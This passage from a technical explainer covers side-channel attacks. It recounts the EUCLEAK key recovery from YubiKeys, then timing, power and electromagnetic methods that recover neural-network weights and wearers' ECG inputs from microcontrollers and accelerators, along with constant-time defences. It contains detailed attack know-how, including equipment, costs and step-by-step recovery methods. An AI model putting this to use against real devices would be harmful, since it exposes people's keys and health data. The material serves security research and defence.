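A YubiKey doesn't let its user choose or see the private key, so Roche couldn't use one to work out how the leak behaved. Instead, he bought a cheap programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip from another company, Feitian. He could load his own keys onto this card and run signature checks, which do the same division without the countermeasure, on numbers that aren't secret. From these he built a dictionary of 179 reference patterns. He then applied it to the YubiKey, even though its chip and software were slightly different versions.

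He recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes and picked the six whose divisions were easiest to analyse. He recovered the private key from five of them. Matching the patterns by hand took most of a day, though he expects an automated version would take less than an hour.

The attack requires physical possession of the key. The attacker has to open its plastic case, which Roche did by cutting it for a few minutes or digging a hole in a few seconds. The attacker then places a coil half a millimetre across over the chip, whose own packaging can stay closed. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey, Roche used a better oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but he believes the cheaper one would have been good enough. He estimates that the attacker would need the device for less than an hour, provided they could close the case again convincingly, which he did not try. If the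 YubiKey is a second factor, the attacker also needs the victim's password. Each online account has its own private key, which the attacker must record separately.

In late 2024 the security firm NCC Group tried to repeat Roche's work in two weeks with a home-made coil. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that they captured the leaking signal but ran out of time before recovering a key. Capturing the signal may therefore be easier than recovering the key. Roche's project ran for two years, and he gave it up as a failure in 2023 before returning to it.

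#### How the flaw went unnoticed, and what the vendors did

According to Roche, the vulnerable software was in use for more than 14 years and went through about 80 certification evaluations at the two highest levels for resistance to attack. The same laboratory did all of them, and none caught the flaw. Roche does not establish why, but he quotes an earlier academic paper that considered this division method safe because nobody had published an attack on it. If the evaluators thought the same, they would have had little reason to examine it. Roche noticed the flaw only because the operation took a different time in each run, which is surprising for such a sensitive step.

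Roche told Infineon and Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, about the flaw in April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's software with its own, and in May it began shipping devices with firmware 5.7, the first version that is not affected. Older devices stay vulnerable because their firmware cannot be updated. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate (4.9 out of 10) and says there is no replacement programme. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that the company later said it considers replacement requests case by case. Both Yubico and Roche advise people to keep using the affected keys, because logging in without one exposes them to phishing, a much more common danger.

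Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a working patch, which makes the random number as long as k. In the conference talk *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) noted that the company had still made no public statement. He listed corrected software for Infineon's newer chip families but none for the older family in the YubiKeys. Germany's certification authority issued new certificates for three computer security chips with patched software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. STMicroelectronics, a rival manufacturer, says its certified products are unaffected because they compute the inverse in constant time.

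### From keys to neural networks

Like a key, a network's weights stay the same from one inference to the next. An attacker with their own copy of a watch can record it processing as many different inputs as they like, then run the same correlation attack on the products of weights and inputs. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, like a byte of an AES key. The attacker can search for each weight separately, so a layer with 10,000 weights needs 10,000 small searches instead of one infeasibly large one.

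Multiplication separates the guesses less well than the S-box does. Doubling a binary number only shifts its bits to the left, so the number of 1s stays the same. For an input of 5, a weight of 2 gives 10 (1010 in binary) and a weight of 4 gives 20 (10100), and both products contain two 1s. The two products have equal Hamming weights for every positive input, as long as they fit in the register, so an attacker who measures only those Hamming weights can't distinguish a weight of 2 from a weight of 4, even with unlimited traces. The attacker has to look at another value, such as the running sum after the chip adds the product to a nonzero number.

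Unlike a fixed secret key, the wearer's heart signal changes at every inference. Kocher noted in 1996 that his timing attack fails if the device picks a new secret exponent each time. The attacker therefore has to learn what they can from each run separately, for example by profiling a copy of the device beforehand or by applying statistics to the many operations inside one trace (horizontal analysis).

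EUCLEAK shows that a secret used only once can still be recovered. Each signature used a new k, and Roche found it from that signature's trace alone. But he had two advantages that someone attacking a heart signal lacks. Every k led to the same private key, so he could discard 194 of his 200 recordings and still succeed. An attacker who recovered only six of 200 heartbeats might learn the shape of a beat but could learn little about the rhythm. Roche could also check his answer against the public signature, whereas an attacker who reconstructs an ECG usually has nothing to compare it with.

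However, the attacker can use an approximate answer here, whereas an AES key with one wrong bit decrypts a message to nonsense. If an attacker reads the ECG samples 3, 12 and 5 as 4, 11 and 5, the peak is still there, and the example neuron from earlier would still detect it, with an output of 9 instead of 12. Slightly wrong weights are often good enough too, because small changes to a network's weights usually have little effect on its answers.

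Recovered health data can still be useful if its errors are small in value, but power analysis can also make large errors. The numbers 12 and 192 both contain two 1 bits, so an attacker who relies on Hamming weights may confuse them. In an ECG, the attacker could reject a sample of 192 between neighbours of 3 and 5 as implausible. The attacker can't check a random key this way, because every byte is equally plausible whatever its neighbours are.

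## Reading inputs from durations and visible power patterns

If a program takes longer for some numbers than for others, an attacker can use its timing to learn about those numbers without counting bits. The time a neural network's arithmetic takes can also depend on its numbers, as in the square-and-multiply program whose timing reveals RSA keys. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji and colleagues used such timing differences to recover the inputs and weights of networks on small processors. A single run can contain enough of these differences to reconstruct an input, which matters because each heartbeat happens only once.

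### The scenario and the three processors

In the fitness-tracker scenario of *Leaky Nets*, the attacker first feeds the tracker known inputs and records how long each operation takes. Later, while the tracker processes the wearer's ECG, the attacker records it again, using an electromagnetic probe or a small malicious circuit hidden in the device, and compares the new recording with the old ones. The attacker takes these measurements without interrupting the tracker. Maji and colleagues assume the attacker has already used other researchers' methods to work out the order of the operations and the number of layers and neurons.

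The laboratory conditions, with idle peripherals and a trigger signal, were better than an attacker could expect in that scenario. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) lists idle peripherals among the attack's requirements, along with a method tailored to the particular microcontroller. According to the survey, an attacker must also know the network's weights to recover inputs, but the same research includes a way to extract them.

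The three processors differ in which operations they have circuits for:

| | ATmega328P | ARM Cortex-M0+ | Custom RISC-V chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word size | 8 bits | 32 bits | 32 bits |
| Whole-number multiplication | hardware | hardware, 1 cycle | hardware, 1 cycle |
| Whole-number division | software | software | hardware, always 32 cycles |
| Floating-point arithmetic | software | software | software |

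When a processor has no circuit for an operation, a software routine computes it with simpler instructions and may need more steps for some numbers than for others. These processors also run the network's operations one after another, so each occupies a separate part of the power trace. A dedicated accelerator does many multiplications at once, so Maji and colleagues expect that timing a single one would be very difficult.

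### Floating-point inputs

A floating-point number has a sign, a mantissa of at least 1 but less than 2, and an exponent. Its magnitude is the mantissa times 2 raised to the exponent, so 5 is 1.25 × 2². A sensor supplies whole numbers, so a network with floating-point weights has to convert each sample to floating point before multiplying it.

The ATmega328P converts an 8-bit sample by first dividing it by 128 and setting the exponent to 7. While the result is below 1, a loop doubles it and lowers the exponent by one. An input of 5 starts at 0.039 and takes five passes to reach 1.25. An input of 200 starts at 1.5625, so the loop doesn't run. Each pass takes time, so the duration of the conversion reveals the exponent and therefore the sample's approximate size. Five passes mean the sample is from 4 to 7, and no passes mean it is from 128 to 255.

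The attacker learns the mantissa from the multiplications that follow. On this chip, one floating-point multiplication takes about 148 cycles on average, but the number varies with the mantissas of both operands, not with their exponents. One duration isn't enough to identify a mantissa, because many pairs of numbers take equally long to multiply. But the first layer multiplies each sample by many different weights, 48 of them in the earlier example, so the attacker gets a list of 48 durations. The attacker compares it with a table, prepared in advance, of the list each possible mantissa would produce, and picks the closest match. Maji and colleagues say that the first layers of current networks contain more than enough different weights to identify every 8-bit input exactly.

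The attack needs both parts, as the three ECG samples from the example neuron show:

| Sample | Passes through the loop | Exponent | Mantissa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Samples 3 and 12 have the same mantissa, so their multiplications take equally long and only the conversion distinguishes them. Using both measurements, Maji and colleagues exactly recovered every test image they show, including a horse, a ship and a handwritten zero.

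Maji and colleagues could not repeat this so easily on the other two processors. The conversion leaks almost nothing on the Cortex-M0+ and takes constant time on the RISC-V chip, so the attacker doesn't learn the exponent. Without the exponent, the samples 3, 12 and 5 become 1.5, 1.5 and 1.25, and the peak at 12 disappears. Multiplication times on the Cortex-M0+ also vary less, so finding the mantissa there takes many more weights. They call input recovery on both chips difficult but not impossible. They did not try it with an ECG, which might be somewhat easier to recover than a photograph, since different numbers with the same mantissa differ by at least a factor of two and neighbouring samples are usually closer together than that.

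This leak exists only where software does the floating-point arithmetic. Many networks for small chips use whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers because they take less memory and energy. Some larger microcontrollers have a floating-point circuit, which usually takes the same number of cycles for any ordinary number.

### Division by 255

Image networks often expect inputs between 0 and 1, so the program first divides each 8-bit value by 255. The ATmega328P has no division circuit and uses long division in binary. At each step, the routine doubles the remainder. If the result is at least 255, it subtracts 255 and writes a 1 in the quotient, and otherwise it writes a 0. Dividing 12 by 255 goes as follows:

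| Step | Doubled remainder | Subtraction | Quotient bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 48 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 96 | none | 0 |
| 4 | 192 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 384 | leaves 129 | 1 |
| 6 | 258 | leaves 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | none | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | none | 0 |

Only the steps with a subtraction write a 1 to the quotient. These steps take longer and show up in the power trace as a double peak instead of a single one, so an attacker can read the quotient from the trace bit by bit.

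The quotient in the table, 00001100, is the number 12 in binary. For every input from 1 to 254, the first eight bits after the binary point are the input itself. The remainder after eight steps is the input again, so the same eight bits then repeat. An input of 85, for example, is 01010101 in binary, so its trace alternates between single and double peaks. The routine in the experiment calculated 15 bits after the binary point, so each input appeared almost twice in a row, and an attacker could use the second copy to check the first.

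Maji and colleagues again recovered their test images exactly. This attack, a clear case of simple power analysis, doesn't require a table of weights or any knowledge of the network, because the division happens before the first multiplication.

On the Cortex-M0+, the duration of the software division is proportional to the number of 1s in the quotient, so the duration leaks information there too. The total duration reveals only how many 1s there are, so the attacker has to see the individual steps to find their positions. The attack fails on the RISC-V chip, whose hardware divider takes 32 cycles for every input. It also fails if the program never divides. A developer can avoid the division by making the first layer's weights 255 times smaller, and the network gives the same answers from the raw inputs. Programs for ECGs may scale their samples in other ways, for example by subtracting an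 average and dividing by a measure of spread. A division routine of the same type would still leak the bits of its result, but those bits would no longer be a direct copy of the sample.

### Skipped zeros

Multiplying by zero gives zero, so some programs and chips save energy by skipping the multiplication when an input is zero. An attacker can tell from the time saved which inputs were zero. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background is zero and the pen strokes are not, so Maji and colleagues could recover the outlines of digits reasonably well. The method does not work for ordinary photographs, which contain few zeros, and an ECG sample is seldom exactly zero either.

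Zeros are common in the later layers, however, because ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero. The example neuron gives 12 for a small peak and 0 for a flat stretch. If the next layer skipped zeros, the network would spend more time on the peaks, and an attacker who could time each position along the recording might learn when each heartbeat occurred without knowing any of the sample values. No published experiment on a wearable has shown this, but *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) used the timing of skipped zeros to predict which class an embedded network had chosen.

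Large processors skip zeros too. *FeatureBleed* (2026) confirmed that inference time on the matrix unit of recent Intel server processors depends on the number of zeros, and reproduced the leak on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Energy measurements and tests at a locked clock frequency supported zero skipping as the explanation.

Skipping multiplications can weaken a program even when the skipping is meant to protect it. The MACPruning defence leaves out some multiplications to make power measurements harder to interpret. *Double Strike* (2026) attacked it on a Cortex-M4, a more powerful relative of the Cortex-M0+, using a test network with whole-number weights and a first layer of five neurons. The attack could recover 96% of the important weights because the defence made the program's path depend on which multiplications it skipped.

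### Finding weights from a change of sign

To recover weights, the attacker controls the inputs and watches the activation function. A typical ReLU routine follows one of two paths, depending on whether the sum is positive. For whole numbers on the ATmega328P, the routine takes 10 cycles if the sum is positive and 7 if it is zero or negative. The difference is one cycle on the other two processors, but all three leak whether the sum is positive.

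The attacker sets all the inputs to zero except one, so the sum is

bias + weight × input

and then raises that input from 0 towards 255 until the duration of the ReLU changes. Maji and colleagues demonstrate this on a neuron with a bias of 108 and nine weights between −8 and 8. With all inputs at zero, the sum is the bias itself, and the duration shows that it is positive. A negative weight then pulls the sum down as its input rises:

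| Weight | First input at which the sum is no longer positive |
|---|---|
| −1 | 108 |
| −3 | 36 |
| −6 | 18 |
| −7 | 16 |
| −8 | 14 |

The attacker sees only the right-hand column and has to work out the weights and the bias. In this example, the bias can be at most 128. A weight of −2 would need a bias of at least 215 to produce the crossing at 108, so the weight must be −1 and the bias 108. The other weights follow by division. For instance, 108 ÷ 7 is about 15.4, so a weight of −7 first brings the sum below zero at 16. For less obvious cases, the attacker uses a table of the crossings for every combination of weight and bias. This table works for any processor.

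Raising an input with a positive weight never changes the sign here, because it only increases a sum that is already positive. The attacker therefore sets the input with the weight of −1 to 200, which lowers the starting sum to 108 − 200 = −92. Raising the other inputs one at a time then brings the sum to zero or above at input values of 46, 23 and 19, which correspond to weights of 2, 4 and 5. The ninth weight is zero, because raising its input doesn't change the sign in either test.

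Several weights can share the same crossing. With a bias of 5, all weights from −5 to −8 would cross at an input of 1. The attacker can then use inputs whose weights are already known to move the starting sum further from zero, which spreads the crossings out.

Trying every value of one input takes at most 256 runs, and halving the range each time takes eight. The attacker can use the same runs for several neurons, because a layer's trace contains the ReLU of each one. Once they know the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and repeat the method on the second.

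#### Floating-point and binary weights

Recovering floating-point weights takes one more step. The attacker gets each mantissa from multiplication times, as with the inputs, but can keep only its seven most significant bits, which causes an error of less than 1%. The ratio between two crossings then shows how much the exponents of two weights differ, but not their absolute size. In the worked example, every recovered number came out four times too large. This doesn't change the stolen network's answers, because multiplying every sum in the last layer by four doesn't change which one is largest.

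Binary networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, need no multiplication. The program adds each input directly if its weight is 1 and negates it first if its weight is −1. The negation takes extra cycles, so an attacker can read all the weights of a neuron at once.

Maji and colleagues tested the complete method on a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. They recovered the floating-point version with errors below 1% and the whole-number and binary versions exactly. The main difficulty on a commercial watch would be controlling the inputs. The first layer must receive one sample at 108 and the rest at zero, but a watch filters its sensor's signal before passing it to the network. An attacker who can change only the voltage at the electrodes would have to find a signal that produces those values after filtering.

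### Constant-time code and its cost

Cryptographers avoid timing leaks by writing constant-time code, which executes the same instructions in the same number of cycles whatever the data. Maji and colleagues applied this method to each leaking operation.

For multiplication, whole numbers that share one exponent per layer replaced the floating-point numbers. Weights of 1.75 × 2⁰, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 1 × 2⁻² become 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25, which the chip stores as multiples of one very small unit. Each weight then takes three bytes instead of four, and the chip can use ordinary whole-number arithmetic.

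For ReLU, they replaced the choice between two paths with a calculation on bits:

output = NOT (sum >> 7) AND sum

The expression "sum >> 7" shifts the 8-bit sum seven places to the right and fills the empty places with copies of the sign bit. This gives eight 1s if the sum is negative and eight 0s otherwise. NOT inverts these bits to form a mask, and AND keeps only the bits of the sum where the mask has a 1.

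| Sum | Sum in binary | Mask | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 01111011 | 11111111 | 01111011 (123) |
| −123 | 10000101 | 00000000 | 00000000 (0) |

The repairs made some operations slower and others much faster. The table shows clock cycles before and after:

| Operation | ATmega328P | Cortex-M0+ | RISC-V chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 multiply-accumulates | 6,828 → 8,541 | 8,406 → 2,258 | 7,530 → 209 |
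| ReLU, floating point | 56–68 → 36 | 87–90 → 10 | 56–77 → 6 |
| ReLU, whole numbers | 7–10 → 19 | 1–2 → 9 | 2–3 → 6 |

The 25 multiply-accumulates became 36 times faster on the RISC-V chip and almost four times faster on the Cortex-M0+, since both have a fast multiplier that the old floating-point routine used poorly. On the 8-bit ATmega328P, each multiplication took twice as long, but simpler additions partly offset this, so the total time rose by only a quarter. Whole-number ReLU was slower on all three chips, but this adds little to the running time because a neuron applies ReLU only once and does a multiply-accumulate for every input.

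Based on these figures, overhead doesn't seem to be a good reason to leave timing leaks in a wearable. A network that already uses whole numbers needs less repair, though it doesn't gain the large speed-ups.

### What still leaks after the repair

Constant-time code removes differences in duration, but the chip still handles different data. The ReLU mask is an especially bad case because its bits are all 1s or all 0s, depending on the sign that the constant-time code was meant to hide. These two values have the greatest possible difference in Hamming weight.

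Maji and colleagues checked this with a leakage test, which statistically compared traces from positive sums with traces from negative sums. The result exceeded the usual threshold for leakage after about 25 measurements. They also showed that correlation power analysis could still find the sign and size of a weight from their constant-time multiplication. They therefore present the repairs as a defence against timing attacks only.

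A failed leakage test shows that information is present but doesn't show that anyone can use it, which later work did. X-Cube-AI, STMicroelectronics' software for running neural networks on its microcontrollers, has a constant-time ReLU, as *Leaky Nets* recommended. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) still determined from side-channel traces whether individual neurons were on (a positive sum) or off. The attack sorted the traces of 12 neurons into two groups by similarity, without knowing in advance what an "on" or "off" trace looked like. Recording the same input several times and taking a majority vote made the result more reliable.

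The attacker can extract weights from these on and off states by looking for inputs at which a neuron switches, much as the older attack used durations. The method belongs to a family of mathematical attacks that *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes as limited to relatively small or simple networks, usually with 64-bit numbers. The paper calls them unsuitable for its own targets, which are larger image networks with 16-bit numbers. A heart-rhythm network on a watch may well be small, but it is unlikely to use 64-bit numbers.

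The on and off states could also expose the wearer's data directly, because they show where the example neuron detected a peak. Skipped zeros would reveal the same information. But the attacker can't take a majority vote here, because the wearer's heart doesn't repeat the same signal.

### Timing leaks in current software libraries

Developers rarely write their own ReLU, so whether a product has these leaks depends largely on the library they use, the compiler and the processor.

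A student project at the Indian Institute of Science gave an early example of how the processor affects timing leaks. It timed CMSIS-NN, a library for ARM's Cortex-M processors, on the chip itself. On the Cortex-M4, the library's ReLU uses masking instructions and its more complicated activation functions look up their results in a table, which prevents the common timing attacks. The Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M3 don't use those instructions, so their ReLU has two paths of different length, and the attack that uses the change of sign works on them.

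*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) surveys several widely used libraries. The most relevant to wearables is TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's library for running neural networks on microcontrollers. The paper reports that three of the library's functions follow different paths for different inputs: the exponential function, sigmoid (which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1) and softmax (which turns the sums of the last layer into probabilities). The cause is usually the exponential function in the underlying mathematics library. The version the paper examines most closely can finish in 11 ways. If the input is above 88.72, for example, the result is too large to store, and the function stops after 17 instructions.

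An attacker can use such a threshold to calculate a weight. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by an unknown weight and passes the product to the exponential function. The attacker varies the input to find where the function first stops early, say at 3.2164. The product at that point is 88.72, so the weight is 88.72 ÷ 3.2164, or about 27.58. Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in the first layer of a network that predicts insurance costs. About 20 search steps per parameter brought the average error below 1%.

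ReLU in TensorFlow Lite Micro was safe with the compiler's usual setting, which optimises for small program size, though Spielman and colleagues describe this as "more by accident than by design". With optimisation turned off, ReLU was not safe, because the compiler turned the same line of source code into two paths.

In their attack, the network ran in a protected area of an Intel processor. The attacker controlled the operating system and could count every instruction without noise, rather than measuring the device physically. They say the attack does not currently apply outside such protected areas, though similar ones may be possible with precise enough timing. The survey shows that the library's own code depends on its inputs, and a watch that uses the library could have the same problem. But a compiler for a watch's processor may produce different instructions, so a manufacturer would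 have to test its own program to find out.

In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) timed five activation functions on a Cortex-M4 running at 84 megahertz. They wrote the functions themselves instead of using a machine-learning library. The plain ReLU always took 9 cycles, because the compiler happened to produce code without separate paths for different inputs. Sigmoid took between about 121 and 212 cycles depending on its input, and GELU occasionally took more than 500.

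One defence is to add a random delay to each function. Tyvodar and colleagues tried this on ReLU, sigmoid and tanh (a relative of sigmoid whose results lie between −1 and 1), which made the three impossible to tell apart by eye. But when they built a profile of each function from 10,000 timings, an attacker could use the profiles to identify the function after about 2,000 measurements. The attack reveals part of the network's design rather than the wearer's data, but it shows that random delays only increase the number of measurements an attacker needs.

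Their constant-time versions avoid the exponential function. They approximate tanh with a ratio of two short polynomials, which always takes the same additions, multiplications and one division, and they derive the other curved functions from it. For inputs far from zero, where the curves are almost straight, a mask selects the limiting value. ReLU does the same arithmetic and discards the result, so an attacker can't recognise it by its speed.

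All five functions then took exactly 108 cycles for every tested input. Sigmoid and tanh ran about a third faster than their ordinary versions did on average, while ReLU slowed from 9 cycles to 108. A version with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh took 88 cycles. The largest error in any function was about 0.001, and for sigmoid and tanh it was below 0.0001. Errors this small are unlikely to change a network's answers often.

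Whether the code runs in constant time still depends on the compiler. An ordinary conditional expression compiled to constant-time code for ReLU, but the other functions needed explicit masks. Tyvodar and colleagues warn that debugging builds are unsuitable and that optimising a whole program at once may bring the separate paths back. They tested single functions rather than complete networks, and studied power consumption in less depth than timing. Each of their masks is 32 bits, either all 1s or all 0s, so it could leak through power in the same way as the mask in the repaired ReLU.

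## Reconstructing an input from a single run by correlation

If the network's code takes the same time to process every number, an attacker must infer the heart signal from small differences in power. The watch processes each heartbeat only once, so the attacker can't compare many runs as they would to recover a cipher key.

The network's first layer provides the missing repetitions because it multiplies each input by many weights. In the earlier example with sixteen sets of three weights, an attacker who knows the weights gets 48 observations of each ECG sample from a single trace.

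### Cutting one trace into many

In horizontal analysis, the attacker cuts the trace into short pieces, one for each multiplication, and lines them up so that each stage of the multiplication falls at the same position in every piece. For each possible value of the sample, the attacker then multiplies that value by the known weights, counts the 1 bits in each product and correlates these counts with the power readings. The weights correspond to the known messages in an attack on a cipher, and the sample to the key.

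Suppose the sample is 6 and the weights are 3, 5, 7 and 9. The products are 18, 30, 42 and 54. In binary, these are 10010, 11110, 101010 and 110110, which contain two, four, three and four 1s. The readings in the table are invented and again assume that each 1 adds about 6 millivolts.

| Weight | Reading (mV) | Predicted 1s if input is 6 | If 12 | If 13 | If 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 113 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
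| 5 | 124 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 120 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 126 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.99** | **0.99** | **−0.08** | **0.96** |

The readings clearly rule out 13. The wrong guess of 87 fits them almost as well as the correct value, 6, but only because there are so few multiplications. More weights would separate the two.

Using more positive weights would never distinguish an input of 6 from an input of 12, because every product of 12 is twice the corresponding product of 6 and so has the same number of 1s in binary. The inputs 3, 24, 48, 96 and 192 also give the same predictions.

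Negative weights help distinguish 6 from 12, because processors store negative numbers differently from positive ones. With a weight of −3, these inputs give −18 and −36, which a 16-bit register stores with fourteen 1s and thirteen 1s. Doubling a negative product removes one 1, as long as the result still fits, while doubling a positive product leaves the number of 1s unchanged. A layer with weights of both signs therefore distinguishes the two inputs, but only by one bit for each negative weight.

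The running sum can also distinguish the two inputs. If it is 5 before the chip adds the first product, it becomes 23 (10111) for an input of 6 and 41 (101001) for an input of 12, so the number of 1s differs. But the attacker has to know the sum up to that point, which means recovering the samples in the order the chip uses them. An early mistake can then lead to errors in recovering later samples.

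Two multiplications with equal weights have the same predicted count, so the second one only helps to average out noise. In a binary network, where every weight is 1 or −1, each input has only two different products.

The attacker must also know which piece of the trace belongs to which weight, and align the pieces. Constant-time code makes this easier because every multiplication takes the same amount of time. A manufacturer who fixes only the timing leaks may therefore make horizontal analysis easier.

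### The single-measurement attack of 2018

Batina and colleagues applied this method to a neural network on the ATmega328P, the 8-bit chip that Maji and colleagues later used for their timing attacks. They opened the chip's package mechanically, held a small electromagnetic probe close to it and recorded the emission during one inference. Signals from the chip marked the start and end of the computation. Every neuron in the network's first layer took every input, so the chip multiplied each input by one weight for each neuron in that layer.

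The network used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. An 8-bit chip stores each number as four bytes, and each byte of the product leaks separately. Batina and colleagues recovered the first two bytes of an input, which contain the sign, the exponent and the seven most significant bits of the mantissa. These bytes determine the input to within about 1%.

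Floating-point numbers also reduce the confusion between 6 and 12. Since 6 is 1.5 × 2² and 12 is 1.5 × 2³, their products have the same mantissas but different exponents. The attacker can usually use the exponent bits to tell them apart.

The attack needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably. A first layer of 20 neurons would supply them, but Batina and colleagues recommend at least 40, which leaves some margin. Under the earlier formula for the number of traces, 20 observations are enough only if the correlation reaches about 0.86, and 40 are enough if it reaches about 0.70. Both correlations are high. Batina and colleagues chose the ATmega328P because it allows measurements with a high signal-to-noise ratio, so a noisier chip would probably need a larger layer.

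The 2018 paper supports the method with correlation plots for the bytes of one input and gives no accuracy for complete pictures. It says that whole-number inputs, such as the pixels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would be easier to recover. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* lists the input attack under MNIST and the Cortex-M3, a 32-bit chip, but in the 2018 paper the input attack is part of the ATmega328P experiments, and the Cortex-M3 experiments recover the network's weights and layout. A 2019 conference poster by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, *Recovering the input of neural networks via single shot side-channel attacks*, presented the attack again, still assuming that the attacker knows the network's architecture.

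### Recovering the weights first

Horizontal analysis requires the weights, which an attacker can recover by running ordinary correlation power analysis on their own copy of the device, using known inputs and treating each weight as the secret. Unlike the timing method that detects a change of sign, this doesn't need a ReLU whose duration varies.

Batina and colleagues recorded 1,000 traces with random inputs between −1 and 1. They tried candidate weights in steps of 0.01 and correlated the predicted Hamming weight of each byte of the product with the traces. The right candidate usually stood out. In one test, the best candidate was 0.890625 and the true weight was 0.89, which is more than close enough for a neural network, although the attack seemed at first to have failed because the bits of the two numbers looked quite different.

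The attacker also has to work out the network's layout. Multiplications and activation functions look so different in the trace that Batina and colleagues could count the neurons by eye. The boundaries between layers were harder to see, so the researchers attacked the same neuron twice, once assuming that it multiplies the network's inputs and once assuming that it multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons. The right assumption produces the higher correlation.

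Once the attacker knows a layer's weights and activation function, they can move on to the next layer, as in the timing attack, and reuse the same traces. The work grows in proportion to the network's size. The Cortex-M3 leaked less clearly than the 8-bit chip and required about twice as many measurements.

*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to convolutional networks. According to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, the stolen copies were 0.01% less accurate than the originals for a simple network and 0.36% less accurate for a convolutional one.

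#### Exact weights by profiling

In *Guess My Weight* (October 2026), Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered all 32 bits of a floating-point weight from a small network on a Cortex-M4 running at 7.37 megahertz.

For profiling, they recorded 50,000 traces with 500 known, random sets of weights. From each trace they kept only the five instants at which the power followed the Hamming weight of the product most closely, and they used these readings to build a template for each Hamming weight. The noise was two to three times as large as the difference between neighbouring Hamming weights, so a single trace revealed little about the Hamming weight.

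In the attack, the network had a fixed weight of 1.43 and the attacker chose the inputs. A 32-bit number has more than four billion possible values, so Fillo and colleagues searched in three rounds. They first tried 40,001 candidates between −2 and 2, then searched in finer steps around the best six, and finally compared individual floating-point numbers.

The six best candidates in the first round were 1.43 itself, 1.43 divided by 2, 4, 8 and 16, and −1.43. As with 6 and 12, these candidates are easy to confuse, because their products have the same mantissa bits and differ only in the sign or exponent. In one sequence of traces, the attack ruled out the 1,024 nearest floating-point numbers after seven traces, but kept choosing a candidate 256 times too small until it had 446 traces.

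That sequence was unusually difficult. Over 100 repetitions with randomly chosen traces, the attack succeeded as follows:

| Attack traces | Exact recoveries |
|---|---|
| 38 | 64% |
| 73 | 88% |
| 138 | 95% |
| 171 | 99% |
| 263 or more | 100% |

An attacker who only wants the wearer's signal doesn't need all 32 bits of each weight, since a tiny error in a weight hardly changes the predicted products. An error of a factor of two changes them more, but Fillo and colleagues showed that profiling can remove such errors with a few hundred traces.

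The conditions favoured the attacker. Profiling and attack used the same circuit board, so the experiment did not test how well the templates work on a second device. The attack recovered only the first weight of the first layer, and a signal from the chip marked the start of the computation. The Cortex-M4 has a floating-point unit, but the default compiler settings left it unused, so a slower software routine did the multiplications. A commercial watch would probably use the floating-point unit or whole-number arithmetic, and its leakage could look quite different.

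The same templates might also work on inputs, because they describe the product of a weight and an input, whichever is secret. If a first layer multiplied one sample by 171 known weights, a single run might reveal about as much about that sample as 171 traces revealed about the weight. Fewer multiplications could be enough for an 8-bit sample, which has only 256 possible values. Fillo and colleagues did not test this.

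### When the chip multiplies in parallel

Horizontal analysis works only when multiplications happen one after another. A chip designed for neural networks does many of them in the same clock cycle, so the attacker can't separate them. In *I Know What You See* (2018), Wei and colleagues recovered pictures from such a design by exploiting the order in which the pixels arrive.

The attack targeted a convolutional network on an FPGA. The network's first layer used a line buffer, a common circuit for processing images. Pixels enter one at a time, row by row, and the buffer keeps the most recent rows. In every clock cycle, a three-by-three window moves one pixel to the right, and the circuit computes all nine products and their sum at once.

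The power in that cycle depends mainly on how the contents of the window change, which involves 12 pixels, nine in the new window and three that have just left it. The attacker can't measure a single multiplication, but each reading depends on only a small patch of the picture. In simulations of the line buffer, the unit that does these calculations used more than 80% of the power.

Wei and colleagues recorded the power with an oscilloscope at 2.5 billion samples a second. The chip's supply lines acted much like a capacitor, so each cycle's power spilled into later cycles. To correct for this, they fitted a charging and discharging curve to each cycle, estimated how much of its power spilled over, and subtracted that amount from the cycles that followed.

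#### Silhouettes and templates

The simpler attack needs no preparation. When the window moves across a uniform background, the old and new pixels are the same, so few bits flip and power consumption stays low. The attacker marks every low-power cycle as background, which leaves a silhouette of the object.

Wei and colleagues tested this on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST. To judge the silhouettes, they used a separate network, which correctly classified 99.2% of the original digits and 81.6% of the silhouettes. With a window of five by five pixels, accuracy on the silhouettes dropped to 64.6%, because a single pixel of pen stroke anywhere in the window makes the whole window look like foreground. This thickened the strokes and could make a 1 look like an 8.

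The second attack recovers shades of grey but requires profiling. The attacker runs their own pictures through the accelerator and records the 12 pixels processed in each cycle and the power used. They do this for nine of the layer's 64 sets of weights. They then look up the power readings from the victim's picture in these records to get a list of possible patches for each position. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the attacker picks the combination whose overlapping pixels match best.

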